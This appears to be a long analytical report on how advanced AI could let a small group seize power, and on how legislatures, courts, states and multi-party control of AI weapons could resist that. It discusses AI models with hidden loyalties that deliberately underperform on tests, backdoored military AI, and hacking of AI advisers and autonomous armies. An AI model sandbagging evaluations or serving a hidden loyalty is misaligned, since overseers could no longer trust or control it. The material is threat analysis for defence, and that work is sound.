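When Forethought published its report in April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test for AI models. Forethought expected the number of leading developers to fall further, partly because of cost. It cited an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by early 2027, and said data centres could cost hundreds of billions. Once a model exists, serving one more customer costs very little, and industries with high upfront costs and low marginal costs tend towards monopoly.

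Technical progress partly offsets this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given quality falls about threefold a year. At that rate, if chip prices stay the same, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $37 million in three years. High costs may keep newcomers from catching the leaders, but not from reaching the level the leaders had a few years earlier.

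A bigger worry is that the first company to automate its AI research could improve its models much faster than rivals that still depend on people, and the better models would then do the next round of research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "winner takes all" dynamic. Forethought adds that the leader could prolong its advantage by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

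A government could also end the competition by merging the leading projects. A congressional commission and others have called for a Manhattan Project for AI. A single project would be easier to guard against spies and terrorists, and it could pool the country's chips. But it would have no domestic rival, and Forethought thinks the project's lead could last many years, so its internal rules would matter a great deal.

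### Fewer people inside each developer

Many employees of AI companies can use versions of the latest models with few safety restrictions, and the public gets a more restricted version some months later. Stix and colleagues expect companies to hold more back. A model that can replace AI researchers helps its developer stay ahead, while releasing it would help competitors too. Companies might therefore never release some systems.

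Companies would also have good reason to stop most of their staff from using a model that can design weapons. Forethought fears that these limits won't apply to leaders. A chief executive could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use, arguing that it saves time or reduces legal liability, and a president could cite national security. Employees would find it hard to prevent this even if they wanted to.

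Automation would remove many of the users outside the group. Researchers can use the strongest models today because their work requires it, but they would no longer need access if AI did that work, as it increasingly does at Anthropic.

Executives also influence how a company divides its computing power, which can matter as much as who has access to its models. Someone with the same model as the chief executive but a thousandth of the chips can run only a thousandth as many copies.

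Outsiders might not know how far ahead the company was. When Forethought wrote, no law required a developer to publish what its internal models could do, and a model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly on tests.

### What a plotter could do with a lead

Such a group could seize power most quickly by hacking an army's machines. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president and a few senior officials keep the best cyber capabilities for themselves while robots replace soldiers. When the legislature resists, the president breaks into many military systems at once, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law.

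This needs an army that already relies on fully autonomous weapons, and no country has one. It also needs most of those weapons to be vulnerable at the same moment. That could happen if AI from one company designed most of them in a hurry, because they might then share the same software and flaws.

A plotter could also hack the AI that advises officers. Forethought imagines a case where most of an army consults the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it to tell everyone at once that a coup has already succeeded. If Singh is right that officers join the side they expect to win, this could work better than capturing a television station. But officers can still phone each other, and the trick fails if they trust a familiar voice more than the AI.

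A head of state could also gain power through political strategy, which requires no robots. With a huge private staff of AI advisers, they could run better campaigns, find legal loopholes, split the opposition and choose which critics to prosecute, until the checks on the office were too weak to stop an executive coup. But this would probably take years, and the lead in AI would have to last that long. It would also work only if far better strategy produces far more power. Nobody knows whether it does, and election results depend on things advisers don't control, such as the economy.

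The last path is to build a new force. Private armies are normally slow to build and easy to spot because they need so many people. In Forethought's scenario, a company replaces its entire workforce with AI, makes years of technical progress in months and builds a vast network of factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company, its chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones and uses the drones to neutralise key officials.

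Such factories would need land, electricity and raw materials, so they would be hard to hide. But a plotter would only have to hide the factories' purpose, since one that makes household robots might be able to switch to weapons. A head of state could build them openly by abusing military procurement to equip a personal guard. Either plan would require AI that can run mines, factories and repairs with hardly any people, and today's AI is far from able to do that.

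### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The company thought the model too dangerous to release to the public. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which offered the model to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

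One private company had decided, by its own criteria, who could use the strongest tool available to defend themselves. Its reasons were good, and the partners gained time to fix flaws. But no law specified whom it had to include, and a less scrupulous company could have kept the model to itself.

Still, access to Mythos was far from exclusive. Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals, was on the list. By July OpenAI had its own cybersecurity model and a similar group of partners, called Daybreak. Anthropic also planned to give 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

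The choice of partners matters as much as their number. Banks and software companies can use such a model to protect their networks, but they have no role in stopping a president who ignores a court ruling. To stop such a president, legislatures, courts and election authorities would need access too.

### The White House as gatekeeper

The US government soon wanted a say in who could use these models. In May the Department of Commerce agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful systems, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports. In early June President Trump signed an order creating voluntary government reviews of new models for up to 30 days before release. The order gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

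Within days, the administration had effectively blocked a new model anyway. It disagreed with Anthropic about whether Fable 5 was safe to release and imposed export controls on it, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Anthropic took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with an order barring foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, the government let Mythos 5 return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

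These restrictions were brief. The administration lifted the export controls at the end of June, although the Department of Commerce kept the power to withdraw access. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress says this formalised government approval for releasing the most advanced models.

Later that month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that the administration would not publish its finished review framework, so the public did not know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" got early access. The framework was still unpublished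 on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

None of this gave the president exclusive access. The stated purpose was cybersecurity, the tightest limits lasted only weeks, and there is no public evidence that officials used a restricted model against political opponents. But a president who can decide who else gets a model could give it to allies and deny it to the opposition. Because the rules are secret, legislators and judges can't easily tell whether the government is applying them fairly.

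In June, the administration came close to taking control of access to AI within a few weeks, using export controls and requests that companies found hard to refuse. This also weakens the common reassurance that a president would need new legislation to take such control. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide who gets access, but it also commands the army.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

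In July 2026 Anthropic published two mathematical attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use, so the company could describe both openly.

Anthropic was much more secretive about the next discovery. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found them in recent months while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

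The public got its first warning three days earlier, when the National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government systems to switch sooner to newer encryption (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency cited private disclosures from AI companies. On the same day, it and other officials said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

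In the closest known case to exclusive access, a few people at two companies, and later some officials, knew for a time of flaws in systems that almost everyone depends on. The companies and the executive branch decided together when everyone else would find out. Someone who could break the right encryption could read opponents' messages, and someone who could forge digital signatures might be able to send false orders or software updates that military machines would accept.

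There is no evidence that the December weaknesses would allow any of this. The companies named no algorithms, and said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer standards do not share the weaknesses. They also reported the weaknesses instead of exploiting them. Since both companies found some, neither could count on being the only one able to find such flaws.

Independent discovery is an important protection, and it gets much stronger with more competitors. Suppose that one company has found a particular flaw, and each rival has a 10% chance per month of finding it too. After six months, the company has a 53% chance of still being the only one that knows about the flaw if it has one rival, but only an 8% chance if it has four.

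But a flaw that no rival finds can remain useful long after other companies have matched the model that discovered it. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own encryption over several years, and have now brought the work forward to the first half of 2027. Organisations with less money and fewer engineers may take longer. A plotter whose AI is only a few weeks ahead could therefore find a flaw that remains exploitable for years.

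### Would rivals catch up in time?

Sceptics can point out that AI capabilities spread quickly. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier, so the group that led in April 2025 has not visibly shrunk. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be months rather than years away. A plotter's opponents can expect similar tools just as soon.

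This is a good objection to the scenario in which a leader slowly outmanoeuvres everyone else, because a lead of a few months would run out long before the next election. It is less convincing for a faster plot. The comparison also covers only models the public can use, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. Anyone who downloads an open model would also still need the chips to run a million copies of it.

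How long a lead has to last depends on how fast AI is improving. Let a company be *L* months ahead of its nearest rival when AI takes over its research, and let that make its progress *s* times faster. The rival reaches the same point *L* months later. By then the leader is ahead by

*s* × *L*

months of progress at the old speed. With a three-month lead and a tenfold acceleration, that comes to 30 months.

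*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that more computation, better algorithms and improvements made after training together have the same effect as increasing the computation behind the best models more than thirtyfold a year. At exactly thirtyfold, a three-month lead is equivalent to having about 2.3 times as much computation, and 30 months of progress is equivalent to having about 5,000 times as much. The same paper puts the whole improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at about ten millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, a leader with 30 months of extra progress would be ahead by roughly half the distance between GPT-2, which was barely coherent, and GPT-4, which could answer questions fluently.

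The tenfold figure is only an assumption. Companies can't speed up chip production or long experiments as easily as they can speed up thinking. If the pace of progress only doubled, the three-month lead would equal six months of progress at the earlier pace. The rival would also be only three months behind on the calendar. Three months might be long enough to hack an automated army, if one existed, but probably not to build a new one.

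A lead long enough for a coup therefore looks unlikely while several companies stay this close together. It becomes much more plausible if automated research greatly speeds up the leader's progress, if the leader sabotages its rivals, or if a government merges the companies. Automated research could have this effect even if nobody intended a coup, and outsiders might not notice until it was well under way.

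### The risk of sharing

The obvious defence is to give more people access. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping the strongest AI available to many parties, within and across countries, and spreading data centres and chip production among democracies. But the capabilities that would help a legislature defend itself could also help criminals. In August 2026, the signatories of an open letter on cyber defence predicted that attackers would use AI to carry out more attacks, and more complicated ones, in the months ahead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

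A simple model shows how the two risks change as more organisations hold a dangerous capability. Suppose that each holder has a 1% chance per year of trying to seize power with it, and that each of the others has a 70% chance of stopping the attempt. With *n* holders, the chance of a successful seizure is then about

*n* × 1% × 0.3^(*n*−1).

Suppose also that each holder has a 0.2% chance per year of letting criminals get the capability. With *n* holders, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.998^*n*.

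| Organisations with the capability | Chance that one of them seizes power | Chance that criminals get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.27% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 1% |
| 20 | Almost zero | 3.9% |
| 150 | Almost zero | 26% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The first few additional holders provide most of the protection against a coup, while the risk of a leak keeps growing with each holder added. The best number of holders also depends on how bad each outcome would be. If a leak could help someone start a pandemic, even five holders might be too many.

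The model assumes that the holders are independent and willing to oppose each other. Five companies that all need the same president's approval to operate might protect a country little better than one company would. The holders would also have to notice the coup attempt, which is difficult if the plotter's work happens on private computers.

Forethought recommends different rules for different AI capabilities. It would give the public access to general reasoning and political strategy capabilities if possible, and otherwise many people in the AI companies, their auditors, the executive branch and the legislature. It would let powerful AI develop weapons only under substantial government oversight. It recommends using strong cyber capabilities first to secure AI companies, government systems and essential infrastructure, while several people monitor their use.

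A country can partly protect itself from cyber attacks without giving anyone else the means to carry them out, because once defenders have repaired a flaw, it no longer matters much who knows about it. Project Glasswing and the rush to replace vulnerable encryption both take this approach. An electorate or a divided legislature can't be repaired in this way, so protecting it from a superhuman political strategist requires giving the other side one too.

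## What legislatures, courts and elections can still do

A president with better AI than anyone else still has no legal right to spend money that Congress has refused to approve, disobey a court order or stay in office after the term ends. But other people have to enforce these limits, and many of them work for the president.

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that practical constraints have limited American presidents more than the Constitution has. Nobody can supervise nearly three million federal employees. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". But AI staff trained on a president's speeches and decisions could apply that president's wishes in every office, even on subjects the president has never thought about.

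In one hypothetical case, an American president has replaced most civil servants with loyal AI. In March of an election year, the president declares an emergency and has the Treasury freeze the bank accounts of 20,000 opposition groups and donors. A federal judge orders the Treasury to release the money, but the president ignores the order. In September the president blames a foreign power for a cyber attack on election computers and postpones the November vote. Forethought describes a similar executive coup, in which the leader's own AI carries out the cyber attack.

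| Point in the example | Who can act | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| The year before: the government buys the AI | Congress | One chamber willing to refuse the money |
| March: the Treasury freezes the accounts | Courts | A judge who hears the case in time |
| April: the president ignores the judge | Banks, the House and the Senate | Banks that obey the judge, or 67 senators |
| September: the president postpones the election | States and the press | Governors who hold the vote anyway |
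| 20 January: the president's term ends | Everyone who takes the president's orders | Agreement on who is now president |

### Money

Congress would find it hard to pass a law restricting the president's AI, because the president could veto it and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Refusing to pay for the AI is much easier, because both chambers have to approve federal spending and either can block a purchase by not voting for it. Congress also can't fund the army for more than two years at a time, so even a robot army would regularly need new funding.

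Treasury staff carry out Congress's spending decisions by making some payments and not others. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, led by Elon Musk, moved to take over the Treasury's payment systems. The American Constitution Society (2025) warned that this could let the president stop payments that Congress had approved. A president whose AI ran the system could also pay for things Congress had refused to fund, with no clerk there to object.

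Cutting off money also has less effect on machines than on people, because software keeps running when salaries stop. During the government shutdown of 2018–19, air traffic controllers went weeks without pay. On 25 January 2019 a shortage of controllers briefly halted flights into LaGuardia airport in New York, and President Trump agreed to reopen the government that day.

An AI system still needs electricity and replacement chips, and companies that supply them without a lawful budget may never get paid. That pressure would remain after automation, but it takes months to work. Congress is acting late if it starts withholding money only after the president has frozen the accounts, when it could have refused to buy the system a year earlier.

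### The court order

The judge in the example can declare the freeze illegal within days. Making the Treasury obey is harder, because the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, and so for the president.

Human officials are an unreliable safeguard for court orders, even before anyone replaces them with AI. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) counts 1,444 immigration cases since January 2025 in which judges documented that the federal government had not complied with their orders. Lawfare's first list, published in April 2026, had 300 cases. The number has grown partly because Lawfare found cases it had missed.

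Judges can hold officials in contempt of court, which can lead to fines or jail. Few had done so by February 2026, according to De La Hoz's *Judges Have One Defense Against Trump They (Mostly) Haven't Used Yet* (2026). Contempt is also slow. In March 2025 a judge told the government to turn back planes carrying Venezuelan deportees, and the planes landed in El Salvador anyway. Fifteen months later, judges were still moving to revive the contempt case, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ's defiance backfires as judges move to revive contempt case* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Judge Finds Trump Admin in Contempt for Wrongful Deportation* reports that a judge in another case did hold the administration in contempt, for wrongly deporting a Salvadoran man.

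Contempt of court works by frightening people. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) adds that officials who carry out illegal orders may face prosecution under a later president, while the law protects the jobs of those who refuse. An AI system has no job to lose and can't go to prison. If AI ran the Treasury, the judge could threaten only the few people at the top, and the president could pardon them for criminal contempt.

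But banks hold the 20,000 accounts, so the judge could order the banks to release the money. Bank managers are human, and they expect to be in business under the next president. The president could threaten them with investigations, which AI would make cheap to run. Still, the president would have to frighten dozens of companies, some of which will complain publicly, instead of giving one instruction to a loyal system. Courts are much stronger when carrying out an order depends on people the president doesn't employ.

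O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically. The Treasury's system would then release the accounts without waiting for the president. Its designers would have to decide what it should do if two judges disagreed, and make sure nobody could forge an order.

### Impeachment

Once the president ignores the judge, Congress can remove the president from office. The House can impeach by a simple majority, but the Senate needs two-thirds of the senators present to convict. In January 2021 the House impeached Trump one week after the storming of the Capitol. A month later, when Trump had already left office, 57 senators voted to convict and 43 to acquit, ten votes short of conviction.

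A president therefore needs only 34 loyal senators to avoid removal. An American president keeps the powers of the office during the Senate trial, whereas Yoon lost his as soon as South Korea's Assembly impeached him. AI staff could use the weeks of the trial to win over undecided senators. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes lobbying tailored to each member of Congress, with offers of money and superhuman AI help for their next campaign.

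If the Senate convicts, the vice-president becomes president at once. AI staff designed to obey the lawful president would immediately start taking orders from the new one, and could make the removal go more smoothly than human staff would. If the systems were loyal to the removed president personally, they would keep obeying that person, and the new president might not have the passwords. Congress would have to settle whom the systems obey when it funds them, because by the time of a trial it would be too late.

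### The postponed election

Postponing an election isn't always a power grab. Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945 because Parliament repeatedly extended its own term during the Second World War. The United States held wartime elections on schedule in 1864 and 1944. Congress sets the date of American elections by law, and the president has no power to change it. Under the Twentieth Amendment, the president's term ends at noon on 20 January even if there has been no election.

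The president in the example needs an emergency as an excuse. Rozenshtein points out that the United States has more than 40 national emergencies in force, and that courts usually defer to presidents who invoke one. Past crises eventually ended, but a constant threat of AI-enabled attacks might not. *The Unitary Executive* (2024), a law review article, cites a December 2020 draft of a presidential order to seize voting machines. It warns that a president with a strong theory of executive power might claim a right to order such a seizure and to delay the certification of a rival's victory.

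AI loyal to the president can't cancel a US election from Washington alone, because state and local officials run the polling stations. If their computers were damaged, these officials could still hold the November vote if they had paper ballots and voter lists that don't depend on those computers. In a country where a single national commission runs elections, a president whose AI runs the commission would not face this obstacle.

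Postponing the election is also risky for a would-be dictator, because in Fearon's model a cancelled election is the shared signal to protest. The faked cyber attack makes this signal less clear, since some people will think a delay is reasonable, but 20 January is another obvious date for soldiers and officials to stop obeying. The president might do better to hold the election on time and make it unfair. Freezing the opposition's money in March already makes it unfair, so obeying the judge in April could matter more for democracy than anything that happens in September.

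### States with their own forces

American governors command the state police and, normally, the National Guard. In the example, governors could use both to protect polling stations and prevent the arrest of election officials. But the president can take control of the Guard. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower put the same soldiers under federal command and also sent paratroopers, and the students went to class. A president could use the same power to send the Guard away from polling stations, leaving governors with only the police.

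Regional forces can help either side in a coup. In Brazil, a governor helped stop one in 1961. After President Jânio Quadros resigned, the three military ministers tried to prevent Vice-President João Goulart from succeeding him. Leonel Brizola, governor of Rio Grande do Sul, fortified his palace with state police and appealed for support over a radio station he had commandeered. The commander of the federal army in the region joined him, and Goulart became president in September, though with reduced powers. Less than three years later, the governors of Minas Gerais and São Paulo supported the coup that overthrew Goulart.

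Brizola's police only had to hold out against the Brazilian army until a general changed sides. An automated army loyal to the president would have no general who could do that. State forces could still make a takeover more destructive, which in Fearon's model makes both sides more willing to accept elections. That protection would be weak if the president's drones could disable the police within an hour.

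### The press

Journalists can't block an order and can only inform the people who can. They often learn about abuses from insiders. O'Keefe and colleagues list the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the torture at Abu Ghraib among the scandals that employees brought to light. Government AI would keep secrets by default, so officials might give it their most controversial work.

Rozenshtein also worries about the volume of AI propaganda. The First Amendment doesn't limit the government's own speech, so a president could have AI send every citizen a different message. In one of Rozenshtein's examples, Congress is investigating a presidential scandal. A parent in Ohio who worries about crime reads that the investigation threatens police funding, while the law student next door reads about "partisan witch hunts", and the two no longer agree on the basic facts.

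But some facts are hard to hide. The 20,000 groups know they can't use their accounts, and everyone will know whether there was a vote in November. Reporters might miss the planning of a coup but could still report what the government did, provided people had somewhere to read the reports and some reason to believe them.

### Speed and information

AI gives the executive an advantage over all these bodies because it can act before they respond. Suppose that human staff at the Treasury can freeze 500 accounts a day. The full list would take them 40 days, so a judge who stopped them after four days would protect 90% of the accounts. If AI froze all 20,000 in an hour, the same judge would protect none. At a rate of *v* accounts a day, a judge who needs *t* days comes too late for

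*v* × *t*

accounts, up to the whole list. After that the judge can only order the government to undo the damage, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that such remedies are harder to obtain.

Even a lawful government without AI can act faster than courts can review its actions. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers against protesters who had blockaded central Ottawa, and banks froze more than 200 accounts. The emergency was over within ten days. Almost two years later, a federal court ruled that declaring it had been unreasonable.

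A waiting period would help more than faster judges. If mass account freezes took effect only after five days, the judge in the example could rule in time, however fast the AI was. But legislators would probably allow exceptions for emergencies, because terrorists and fraudsters could empty their accounts during the wait. The president in the example has already declared an emergency, so the freezes could still take effect immediately.

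The executive also controls much of the information that judges and legislators need. American courts traditionally presume that officials have acted properly, a doctrine known as the presumption of regularity. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) collects cases since January 2025 that give judges reason to drop that presumption. But a judge who no longer trusts the government's account needs another way to find out what happened.

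This is hardest in matters of national security. Rozenshtein uses law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for AI that nobody can fully explain and that official secrecy also hides. If the Treasury said its AI had linked the 20,000 groups to terrorism, the judge might be unable to see the evidence or understand the method. O'Keefe and colleagues add that government AI could hack a rival politician without revealing whose AI it was, so the victim might not know whom to sue.

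AI can create good evidence of illegal orders. DiNapoli (2026), responding to Rozenshtein, considers how an AI model centred on the Oval Office could change presidential records. An order to an AI system normally leaves a log, unlike one a president gives a human aide in a corridor. Courts could learn a great deal from these logs if the president couldn't delete them.

### Taxes and the comparison with oil states

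Citizens can pressure a government by refusing to work or pay taxes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states invested in education and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. If AI did most of the work, governments would lose this reason to care about their citizens.

In 2024, about 84% of US federal revenue came from individual income taxes and payroll taxes. If a fifth of taxpayers refused to pay, and they owed average amounts, the government would lose about 17% of its revenue. If AI companies paid 80% of all taxes instead, the government would lose only 4% from the same protest.

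Forethought and Kulveit and colleagues both compare such a government to an oil state. Treisman's data gave the comparison only mixed support. Many oil-rich dictatorships were also never established democracies, so they aren't evidence of how voters would react if someone tried to take away their power. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report, said in an 80,000 Hours interview that she did not expect countries like the United States to abolish the vote.

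People can have political power without doing paid work. Pensioners do little of it, but politicians court them because they vote. In Alaska, oil paid for most of the state's general budget for decades, and elections stayed competitive. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising residents larger payments from the state's oil fund. Alaskans kept their say over who governed them, though they could also rely on a federal constitution that their governor couldn't change.

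Oil and AI also differ as sources of government revenue. A government can own an oil field and sell the oil abroad, whereas AI companies have private owners and many domestic customers. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, so AI companies might earn much less if most people became poor, unless the companies could sell mainly to one another. A president who depended on these companies for revenue would have to bargain with their executives, which would limit the president but wouldn't give ordinary citizens any more power.

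### Checks with AI of their own

Legislatures, courts and opposition parties can use AI too. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), some federal judges already use it to research cases and draft opinions. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI could read every major regulation and alert members of Congress to anything that might concern them. Citizens would also benefit from cheap legal help, which could allow 20,000 groups to sue the Treasury.

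O'Keefe and colleagues still expect AI to help the executive more than the other branches, because the executive has a single leader and far more tasks to automate. How much AI helps the other branches depends on what slows them down. Suppose a court case takes 30 days, with 20 for reading and drafting and ten for hearings and replies. Even if AI did the reading and drafting instantly, the case would still take ten days, and shortening those would make it less fair because both sides have a right to be heard.

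Congress mostly needs its members to agree, and using AI to read documents faster won't produce that agreement. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* accepts that AI can make oversight cheaper but can't solve Congress's political problems. Thirty-four senators are enough to block a president's removal, and if they want the president to stay, even excellent evidence may not change their votes. AI would probably help Congress most when members don't yet know about an abuse and would object if they did.

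### Slow organisations and powerful losers

The president in the example may never get such capable AI staff. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the AI agents' papers.

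Most work in a ministry is open-ended. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, argues that a bureaucracy would still need humans even with artificial general intelligence. If they are right, a president would struggle to automate the government within a four-year term, and many offices would still have people who could refuse orders.

But the president would need to automate only one part of the Treasury to carry out the freeze, and checking names against a list is the sort of task AI already does well. Courts and legislatures are slow organisations too. If a few powerful agencies adopted AI in three years and Congress took eight, the president would have a five-year advantage.

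A better reason for optimism is that most powerful people would lose from a coup. Generals, judges, senators and business leaders all have influence that a dictator could take away. Dictators without advanced AI often reward their supporters as promised because they still need them. Forethought adds that a dictator with enough AI could replace even close allies after taking power, so anyone the president asks for help should doubt any promise of a reward.

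80,000 Hours expects powerful people to defend their positions "if they are able to tell what's going on". They also have to act while the president still needs them. A senator who privately opposes the president might still wait for others to speak first, and if 34 senators wait, the president survives an impeachment trial.

### Power without a coup

Hadshar thinks a few people could gain control without ignoring a judge or postponing an election. In the scenario Hadshar described to Qureshi, elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from AI run by large technology companies, so the candidates tend to suit those companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the best state benefits wins. Voters are getting richer and willingly accept this. Meanwhile, a small group decides foreign policy and investment, and influences what people believe.

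*Extreme power concentration* tells a more detailed story about an invented company, Apex AI. The US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives, and Apex supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Most citizens who ask their own AI advisers about the merger are using models from Apex or its rival, which give them persuasive arguments for it.

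A court would struggle to find anything to forbid, because judges need a case in which someone has broken a law and harmed a person who can sue. Biased economic advice may not be illegal, and nobody could prove what the president would have decided without it. In the earlier example, by contrast, the judge had a written freeze order and 20,000 obvious victims.

Voters would have a similar problem, because a decision not to block a merger doesn't cross a clear constitutional line of the kind Weingast described. A postponed election does, and everyone knows the date it was due. People could also see that they had become richer, while their loss of influence would be hard to measure. Some might notice and object, but they would have no obvious day on which to expect everyone else to join them.

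This future is far from certain. 80,000 Hours accepts that AI may never become very persuasive, and that competition could keep good models in many hands. Hadshar said in December 2025 that if AI stopped improving, power would probably become only moderately concentrated, within the range of past experience. Voters have fought back against powerful companies before. In 1890, after years of public anger at monopolies, Congress passed the first federal law against them.

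Under that law and later ones, courts could intervene in the Apex story. States can sue to block a merger even when the federal government won't, so one determined state attorney general could bring the case. The state would need economic evidence strong enough to rebut the council's predictions, but the merging companies own the best AI for producing it.

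## Dividing control of key AI systems among several parties

The president who froze 20,000 bank accounts could ignore the judge's later ruling because the Treasury's AI took orders from one office. Multi-party control would require several independent parties to approve before a system acted or anyone changed it. If a judge were one of those parties, the president would have needed the judge's approval before freezing the accounts.

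When a state replaces thousands of soldiers and officials with AI, a plotter no longer needs their cooperation. Dividing control of the AI systems would restore part of that check, because the plotter would again need other people to agree. But a handful of people are much easier to bribe, frighten or replace than thousands of soldiers, so the protection depends on who shares control and who can remove them.

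### Five designs

The main proposals come from Forethought and mostly concern autonomous weapons. They leave many details open, including who would hold the keys. The table gives one possible version for a country like the United States.

| Design | Who holds the keys | What needs approval | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several approvals | Seven officials, chosen by different institutions | Orders to large groups of weapons, and any use inside the country | Two-thirds of the legislature |
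| Separate commanders | Many officers, each with a small group of weapons | Orders to that officer's own group | The legislature, which sets the maximum size of a group |
| Court veto | Judges on call day and night | Nothing in advance, but the judges can block an unlawful order | The legislature, within the constitution |
| Several suppliers | Competing companies | Updates to each company's own systems | The legislature, through procurement law |
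| Off-switch | People outside the chain of command | Nothing in advance, but the holders can shut the weapons down | Two-thirds of the legislature |

Forethought suggests requiring several people's approval for orders to a large group of weapons, and more people's approval for bigger changes of objective. It would apply a similar rule inside AI companies. An AI researcher could refuse to help with sensitive work, such as training a model without safeguards, until several people had approved it. Projects that used more computing power would need more approvals.

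Militaries could divide control of autonomous weapons by keeping today's hierarchy. Junior officers would each control a few weapons, and a general could move a large force only through them. Forethought has also suggested limiting how much autonomous force any one person can command. Suppose a coup takes 3,000 drones and each officer has a 2% chance of refusing. If each officer can command 100 drones, the plotter needs 30 officers, and there is a 55% chance that none will refuse. If the limit is ten drones, the plotter needs 300 officers, and the chance falls to 0.2%. But an army that needs an officer for every ten drones loses much of the saving that made drones attractive, so it would face constant pressure to raise the limit.

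Giving a court a veto is faster than requiring its approval, because an order goes ahead unless a judge objects. This also makes a veto weaker, since a plotter can prevent one by cutting the judges' phone lines for an hour. If the order needed approval, the same sabotage would hold it up. A country could use the veto for operations abroad and require approval for anything at home.

Forethought wants enough suppliers that no single one could enable a coup by subverting its own systems. Having more than one may not be enough. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of having built a hidden loyalty into its weapons. An army with one supplier then has a 5% chance of being entirely compromised. If three suppliers each provide a third of the army, the chance that at least two are compromised is only 0.7%, but the chance that at least one is compromised is 14%. If a third of the army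 is enough for a coup, three suppliers are worse than one, unless the rest of the army fights back.

With ten equal suppliers, a plotter who needed 30% of the army would have to compromise three, and the chance of that is about 1.2%. But there may not be ten independent suppliers, because few companies build the most capable AI. If ten drone makers all used the same company's AI to design their drones, all the drones could have the same hidden loyalty. Forethought therefore wants the suppliers to use AI from different developers.

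The off-switch should be hard-coded so that it works even if the AI has not learned to obey it. It should also need fewer approvals than an attack does. If stopping the weapons took five of seven holders, a plotter who controlled three could keep them running. If it took only two, and each of the four honest holders had an 80% chance of acting, they would stop the weapons 97% of the time. A switch that any one holder could use would be riskier, because an enemy would need to bribe or trick only one person. If each holder had a 1% chance per year of wrongly using the switch, the weapons would shut down by mistake in about 7% of years, compared with 0.2% if two had to act.

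In the United States, public officials would probably have to hold the keys, because the White House's June 2026 memorandum rules out a switch held by a company.

### How a machine can count approvals

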